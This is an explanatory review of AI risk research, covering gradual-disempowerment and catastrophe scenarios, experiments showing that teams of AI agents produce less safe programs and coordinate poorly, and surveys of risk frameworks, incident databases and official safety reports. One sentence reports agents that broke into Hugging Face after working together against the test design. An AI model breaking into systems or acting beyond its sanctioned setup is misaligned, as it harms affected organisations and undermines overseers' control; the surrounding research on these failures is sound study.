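Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and people can no longer tell real news from fake. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Unstable markets crash, false stories hinder efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

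Gradual disempowerment could happen during an economic boom with falling crime, and someone watching for it would need to know who makes the important decisions. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in an obvious disaster, and someone watching for that would need to know how well institutions recover from shocks.

Kasirzadeh also describes a "risk fragmentation problem", in which separate frameworks for social, catastrophic and existential risks leave gaps between them. A severity floor can create such a gap by excluding most of the limited harms in the first step, even though those harms cause the catastrophe in the fourth.

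### Would people let this happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both arguments treat people as onlookers and include feedback that makes matters worse but hardly any that would slow the process. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. The workers AI displaces are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. The EU also protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China controls its companies more tightly, so Jedlička thinks a uniform global decline is unlikely.

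Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They reply that countries which restrict AI may lose power to countries that don't, and that AI surveillance could help governments stop protests before they grow. There is some historical support for each side, since people do resist, but the loom-breakers had little lasting effect. Jedlička's objection is strong against the claim that disempowerment is likely, but weaker against the claim that it is possible. It also doesn't imply that the future is safe, because Jedlička thinks the struggle over AI could itself cause major conflict.

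People might also use AI to defend their influence. An honest AI adviser could warn voters or shareholders that they were losing control, and Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests. But Kulveit and colleagues do not think this is enough, because companies and states will also have capable AI, and their incentives may conflict with what people want. The disagreement is therefore about whether people can keep control of institutions that no longer need their labour, and no past society offers a clear test of this.

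Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but the world largely recovered from it, so it supports her third step much better than her fourth.

### Can anyone test these claims?

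Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that each step in such an argument needs its own evidence. Showing that people delegate many decisions to AI does not show that they can never take them back. Small doubts also compound. If an argument has six steps and each has an 80% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all six are right is only 26% (0.8⁶).

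Researchers can test some of the steps. If AI did a large part of the world's work for many years and workers' share of income stayed near 60%, the third step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument would look doubtful. But they also expect that prosperity could hide a loss of influence, so healthy economic figures would not refute the whole argument. They don't know at what threshold the loss becomes critical, and list this as a research question. People may learn whether a loss is permanent only when it is too late to act. Both arguments are therefore better read as descriptions of what could happen than as forecasts.

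### What happens when agents work in teams

The narrower claim that a group can behave worse than its members is much easier to test. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 artificial patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100, including 28 sepsis cases.

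The agents had two goals: to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which brought the average to at least $1,445, so the agents could not meet both goals and had to decide which mattered more. In the teams, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. In a second task, recommending news articles, the goal of avoiding misinformation conflicted with the goal of attracting readers.

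The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored on safety than a single agent. For sepsis, the score is the share of cases caught. For news, it is the share of the 50 recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Claude model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

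A 59-point gap means the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did. An assessor who tested only single agents would have recorded the better score every time. Testing a team on one task would not have been enough either, because Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had the largest gap on sepsis and the smallest on news.

Srinivasan and colleagues then used another model to read what the agents had written as they worked. On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it once they noticed. Averaged over all five models, the gap was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 when the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. They call the cause diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because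 others are present. Each coder had done its own part, and developers train models not to exceed their instructions.

This explanation is less certain than the gap itself. The researchers randomly assigned agents to work alone or in teams, but they could only observe the three behaviours, not control them. On the news task, these behaviours accounted for just 16% of the gap. The study covers only Claude models, and the researchers deliberately chose tasks on which earlier work had found teams less safe.

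Group chats, reviews of each other's work, and telling every coder to take responsibility for safety did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one coder who had authority to change any part of the program.

### Agents that work for different people

Those teams shared a goal, but agents that meet in everyday use will often work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied 77 scenarios in which several users needed the same limited resource. It compared a single coordinator agent that served every user with teams of agents that each served one user and could message each other.

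| Shared resource | Measure of success | Opus 5: coordinator / team | Sonnet 5: coordinator / team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% / 30% | 32% / 12% |
| Deadline for releasing software | Share of the best possible value | 92% / 81% | 93% / 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84% / 71% | 74% / 65% |

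In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request, such as to eat early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The reasons varied. When the number of researchers sharing a computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group bookings, someone nearly always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before the message arrived. More communication did not always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they could not message each other and relied on shared patient notes.

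The coordinator had the advantage of seeing every request, so comparing it with the clinic teams doesn't measure bad behaviour alone. But the teams did much better once the researchers told every agent to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from any caller. With Opus 5, their success rate rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. The researchers had chosen requests that a current model can handle by itself, so a test with one user and one agent would probably have found a competent assistant and given them no reason to write those instructions.

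Groups of agents can produce different results even when the individual agents behave almost identically from one group to another. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of nine agents chose between services. The researchers gave the agents in a group either the same number or different numbers as part of their input. In two of the models, the agents picked each service at nearly the same rate in both cases, but the groups with different numbers wasted less capacity.

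A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose ten agents choose between two services that can each handle five of them, and every agent picks each service half the time. If they all choose the same one, only five get served. If each chooses independently, about 8.8 get served on average, and if they split evenly, all ten do. Someone who watched a single agent would see the same behaviour in all three cases.

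These experiments suggest that good results for one agent are poor evidence about a group. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had also worked together, although OpenAI had meant to test them separately. None of the experiments shows that humanity is losing control of its institutions.

### Should safety assessments cover systemic harm?

Some safety engineers think assessments should cover more kinds of harm, but not every kind. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of What?*, note that their field has traditionally dealt with physical harm to people, property and the environment. They would add psychological harm, partly because of what societies have learned from social media. They would leave out systemic harm, such as the ways AI can reinforce inequality, because it poses "intractable practical challenges" for current methods. Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept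 Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the meaning of "safety" has already expanded to cover milder harms and new kinds of harm.

Their position makes sense given how engineers work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that engineers begin by defining a system and its setting and identifying its hazards. In the job application example, it is unclear which company should list the harm as a hazard. Neither the writing assistant nor the filter is defective, and neither company can control how many applications people send. If regulators made both companies assess the problem, the companies would probably only speculate, and they might spend less time on faults they could fix.

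Psychological harm from a chatbot is different because the victims can be identified and a company can change the product. The boundary that Fearnley and colleagues propose would have included the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users, so it is sensible for assessing products.

It is less convincing as a reason for nobody to assess systemic harm. Financial supervisors already study how banks that share a model could fail together, and Srinivasan and colleagues measured failures of whole teams with fairly ordinary tests. A company that sells teams of agents could run similar tests before release. Society-wide loss of influence is much harder to measure, and a developer can do less about it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work against a gradual loss of control would have to happen "downstream", in how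 societies adopt AI and meet people's needs; that work is mainly a job for governments.

### Indicators, scenarios and group tests

Kulveit and colleagues propose that researchers track AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. They also suggest measuring how much popular culture AI creates and how complex laws become. Statisticians already publish workers' share of income, but companies may not record which decisions they have left to AI. Some of the indicators are also ambiguous, since laws can become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI.

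Kasirzadeh suggests using computer simulations of how harms combine and setting up a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share what they find. She acknowledges that such monitoring still needs considerable development. The network could reveal a pattern that no single body would recognise, if someone had the job of comparing the results.

Scenarios need less data. Kasirzadeh's story of 2040 sets out a chain of causes that critics can examine step by step, though it gives no probabilities. Jedlička's criticism suggests that the story could be improved by letting it branch where people might resist or governments might change course.

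The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) describes an 18-month project with the Future of Life Institute on how AI affects nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks. People from government, industry, universities and civil society took part, and the project produced policy recommendations and a report on how these risks converge. This fills some of the gaps left by assessing each danger separately. But all four subjects concern security, so the project is better suited to studying sudden catastrophes than a slow loss of influence over the economy, culture or government.

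Srinivasan and colleagues released their software for running teams of agents, and Paliskara and colleagues plan to publish 74 of their scenarios as a benchmark. Running each of these once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, and Paliskara and colleagues say most researchers cannot yet afford such experiments.

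## What surveys of AI risk documents count

Researchers collect many documents, sort what each one covers into fixed categories, and count how many cover each category. A harm missing from most of the documents suggests a common cause rather than an oversight in one assessment.

An early count by Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, covered 16 risk assessment frameworks that governments, companies and nonprofits were using in November 2022. Eleven applied to any sector, and all but one were meant to work outside the region they came from, some with adjustments. But only five of the eleven frameworks that stated their guiding principles included people's ability to challenge an AI decision. A sample of 16 is too small to support many conclusions about the whole field.

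### Which risks the frameworks name

The AI Risk Repository, led by researchers at MIT, is much larger. Its April 2025 version contains 1,612 risks from 65 documents. To build the repository, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched for documents that classify AI risks, asked experts to suggest more, and sorted every risk they found into 24 categories.

| Category of risk | Share of documents that name it |
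|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% |
| Loss of privacy | 59% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% |
| Concentration of power | 41% |
| Environmental harm | 38% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 32% |
| Competition between developers or states | 21% |
| Risks from several AI agents interacting | 5% |
| Welfare and rights of AI systems | 3% |

The average document mentioned 8 of the 24 categories, and none mentioned more than 19. If each document's eight categories had been chosen at random, most categories would appear in 14 to 29 of the 65 documents. Discrimination appears in about 41 and risks from interacting agents in about three, so the omissions are systematic.

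A document can leave out a risk without being mistaken, since some documents deal with a single subject on purpose. Slattery and colleagues themselves added interacting agents as a category only after the first version of their repository. The 65 documents are also not independent judgements, because researchers in this field build on each other's lists. The repository's own categories, for example, extend a list from Google DeepMind.

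Which risk seems to get more attention also depends on whether one counts risks or documents. Risks from interacting agents make up 3% of all the risks in the repository, and risks from competition make up only 1%. But 21% of the documents mention competition, while 5% mention interacting agents. Evidently, a few documents describe many risks from interacting agents, while many documents mention competition once.

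The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (December 2025) added nine frameworks, bringing the total to over 1,700 risks, but gave no new percentages.

### What governments write about

The same group has applied its categories to laws, standards and other official documents in an archive kept by CSET, the Georgetown research centre. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes the pilot, in which the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified over 950 documents. The researchers chose that model after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The project had covered more than 1,000 documents by April 2026, according to a CSET update that month.

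The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that security flaws, unreliable performance, privacy and lack of transparency are among the risks most documents cover. "Governance failure" also ranks high, but the initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model's classifications for this category aren't reliable enough to use. The least covered risks include the welfare of AI systems, interacting agents, concentration of power and environmental harm.

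Researchers and governments neglect some of the same risks, but not all. Environmental harm and concentration of power are among the ten or so categories that appear most often in the repository's frameworks, but they rank near the bottom in official documents. Lawmakers may find it easier to write rules for a security flaw, which has an owner who can fix it, than for a concentration of power that no single company intended.

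Most of the documents are American, so the ranking is weak evidence about Europe or China. Many are federal proposals that never became law. The model also tends to label a risk as covered when a document only uses the language of governance, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative has not finished checking the model's accuracy.

### Developers, researchers and recorded incidents

Neither count shows whether the risks people write about are the ones that cause harm. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) tries to answer this by comparing three sources. It uses model cards, the short descriptions that accompany models on Hugging Face, for developers' views, and an early version of the MIT repository, with 967 risks, for researchers' views. It uses 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which is based mainly on news reports, for actual harm.

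Of 461,181 model cards, only 64,116 had a section on risks. About 85% of those sections had no substantive content, and most of these were unfilled templates. GPT-4o extracted and sorted 37,401 mentions of risk from the other 15% or so.

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and system failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
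| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control over decisions | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

(The first row combines two of the study's categories, and its figure for researchers is what remains after the other five.)

Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups overlook malicious use and misinformation. The evidence that developers overlook malicious use is good, since their 4% is far below 22%. The evidence for researchers is weaker, because the gap between 17% and 22% could partly come from sorting errors. When the team tested GPT-4o on risks that people had already sorted, it chose the right category 83% of the time.

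The comparison also sets kinds of risk against numbers of events. If a framework lists ten risks, including fraud, and fraud then causes half of all incidents, fraud makes up 10% of the list and 50% of the incidents even though the framework hasn't overlooked it. The developers' figures also include duplicates. The team kept these when it calculated the shares, although 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others, so a paragraph on bias that thousands of people pasted into their own cards counts thousands of times.

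Researchers write about social, economic and environmental harm far more often than it appears in recorded incidents. Rao and colleagues call this focus forward-looking, since such harm develops slowly and rarely makes the news. They may be right, but an incident database could not confirm or refute this.

### What developers test and publish

People can name a risk without anyone testing for it. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides tests into three layers: what a system can do, what happens when people use it, and what it does to institutions, the economy and the environment. It finds that most existing tests belong to the first layer. This is partly because developers reuse tests. One test for bias in sentiment, introduced in 2019, reappeared in modified form in the papers on GPT-3 and on DeepMind's Gopher, and Google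 later drew on the Gopher version for PaLM 2. Reuse saves time and makes results comparable, but it doesn't create tests for harms that had none in 2019.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. Each document was scored separately on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand the result.

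Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64, but the way documents were selected and scored exaggerates the gap. An outside study is in the sample because it examines one of the seven subjects, while a developer's report gets a zero for every subject it leaves out. The trend within developers' reports is more informative. The table averages the study's quarterly scores, weighted by the number of models.

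| Subject | 2022 (17 models) | 2023 (38) | 2024 (74) | January–September 2025 (47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Bias | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

Reporting on environmental impact fell most, although several developers had shown they could measure it. One developer told the researchers that the environment had become "a touchy subject", and another said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate. The researchers interviewed only ten people, but these explanations fit the numbers. The decline may not be permanent, because the average across all seven subjects rose from 0.28 to 0.66 in the last quarter of the study, though that quarter included only eleven models.

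Reuel and colleagues left out tests for dangers such as biological weapons, and effects on society as a whole. If a company moved ten people from work on bias to work on biosecurity, its score would fall even if its total work on safety stayed the same. The scores also measure how much a developer disclosed, so a badly designed test can still get a 3.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used a language model to identify 1,178 papers about safety and reliability, then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks in actual use, such as misinformation, persuasion, medicine and finance. Only 4% of the companies' papers matched, compared with 6% of the universities'.

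These percentages are shares of all the papers, including the many about building better models, so they don't mean that 96% of the companies' safety research ignores real use. The gap between companies and universities is small, which makes it hard to blame commercial motives for most of the neglect. Companies lag more clearly in some areas, such as misinformation, on which the researchers counted 53 university papers and 8 company papers after adjusting for shared authorship.

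The keywords were also narrow. For medicine they were "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so the search could miss a paper on whether a chatbot diagnoses patients correctly. The team also excluded system cards, the safety reports in which OpenAI had published its persuasion tests. It found no company papers on addiction or on relationships with chatbots, although OpenAI and MIT reported their trial on dependence in the last month the survey covered.

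Some of the tests that were missing in 2023 now exist. According to *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024), most tests still judge single answers to prompts that researchers wrote, but a small and growing number use real chat logs or simulated users. OpenAI has added emotional reliance to its standard tests, and researchers have begun to test teams of agents. These additions mostly belong to Weidinger and colleagues' second layer, human interaction, rather than their third, systemic impact.

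### Why a mention is not an assessment

The MIT repository counts a risk as covered whether a document gives it one line or a chapter. If a framework's only statement on the subject is that AI "may harm the environment", it still adds one to the total for environmental harm, even though it doesn't estimate the harm or make anyone responsible for it. The 38% of documents counted as covering environmental harm is therefore an upper limit on the share that make it visible, and the true share could be far lower.

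Reuel and colleagues' scale partly solves this by separating vague mentions from results, and Stelling and colleagues' scores for company frameworks do something similar. For official documents, *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rates how firmly each policy deals with each category of risk. The top score is for provisions with enforcement, though it doesn't show that the enforcement works. Only 2% of the ratings reached that score, nearly all of them for the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act.

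The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* collects 2,206 measures against AI risks from 47 documents, and cautions that it shows what people have proposed, not what organisations do or whether it works. It also excludes documents about a single sector, risk or type of AI system, so the American infrastructure reviews and RAND's index of biology tools would not qualify. Yet these examine their subjects more closely than most general frameworks do. A reader who relied on such a collection could wrongly conclude that nobody had examined a risk that specialists had written about at length.

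Counting how often documents mention a risk also doesn't measure how likely it is. Researchers can ask experts to estimate the likelihood, though the answers are opinions. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* reports a survey in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 categories of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe on current trends.

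### What incident databases leave out

Records of actual harm also depend on boundaries, because someone has to decide what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists the choices involved, such as who reports, which kinds of event qualify, and whether a near miss counts. An incident also needs a beginning and somebody who notices it, so these records would probably omit a surge in AI-written job applications that leaves most letters unread.

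The AI Incident Database depends on journalists covering an event and on someone submitting the story. More entries may therefore mean more harm, more press interest or both. Newspapers in different countries concentrate on different AI risks, and the database reflects those differences. Its editors say in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) that uncertainty about causes, severity and the technology involved is unavoidable. *Time* points out that the database puts self-driving cars and chatbots together without much structure, which makes trends hard to see.

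The size of the AI Incident Database depends on whether one counts incidents or news reports. Slattery and colleagues say it contains over 3,000 real cases of harm or near harm, but in January 2025 Rao and colleagues found 869 incidents from 4,406 news reports. The figure of 3,000 is almost certainly a count of reports. Each incident has about five reports on average, so mistaking reports for incidents makes the problem look about five times as big.

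The MIT AI Risk Initiative has used a language model to classify the incidents, which now number about 1,600. In its timeline, fraud and manipulation make up a larger share each year from 2021 to 2025, and systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all incidents. Deepfakes suit a database built on news because they have a victim, a date and often a picture. A person wrongly refused a loan may never learn that software was involved, so the case may never reach the news.

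An older version of the group's *AI Incident Tracker* also sorted incidents by the tiers of the EU's AI Act. It placed 3% in the prohibited tier, 35% in the high-risk tier and the other 62% in neither. If that is roughly right, most of the harm reported in the news comes from uses on which the Act imposes few or no duties. The figure is only indicative, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* says that nobody has systematically validated the classifications, and news outlets favour the kind of deepfake that the high-risk list leaves out.

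### Three editions of the International AI Safety Report

Successive reports from the same source can show how a boundary changes. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. An interim edition came out in May 2024, the first full one in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. All three cover only general-purpose AI, so they exclude a program like the one in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, however much damage it does.

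| Risks with their own section | Editions |
|---|---|
| Fake content and crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliability, loss of control, effects on jobs | 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
| Bias, privacy, copyright, environmental harm, the global divide in AI, market concentration and single points of failure | 2024 and 2025 |
| Risks to human autonomy | 2026 |

The number of sections on risks fell from thirteen to eight. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say they narrowed the report to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They reasoned that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that a narrower report would complement other work, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel.

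This is a defensible way to set a boundary, because readers know what is missing and where they might look for it. Whether the omitted risks stay visible depends on the UN panel and others covering them. The principle fits some of the changes better than others. Copyright disputes hardly depend on the newest capabilities, but single points of failure become more serious as more hospitals, banks and governments rely on the same few models. That risk lost its section just as financial supervisors were paying more attention to it.

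Although the report is narrower than its predecessors, its new section on human autonomy covers a harm that they had treated as minor. A count of sections would miss this addition and show only a loss of five. By early 2026, there were lawsuits, company estimates and several studies on people's dependence on chatbots.

### Britain's institute sets bias aside

When the British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it said the institute would examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The institute would now concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work would not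 change.

Kyle's claim has some merit, since the institute had already put much of its effort into dangerous capabilities and has continued to study persuasion and emotional reliance on chatbots. Specialising also made sense because the institute had security clearances and few rivals in testing models for weapons risks, while many universities can test for bias.

A year later, the International AI Safety Report no longer covered bias. The institute helps to run the report's secretariat, but there is no evidence that this role led to the change. Bengio and colleagues say the writers had full discretion over the content.

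Britain's equality and data protection regulators can still act against an employer or lender whose software discriminates, but they usually do so after people have begun using it. The institute, the British body that companies allow to test their models before release, no longer has bias among its priorities.
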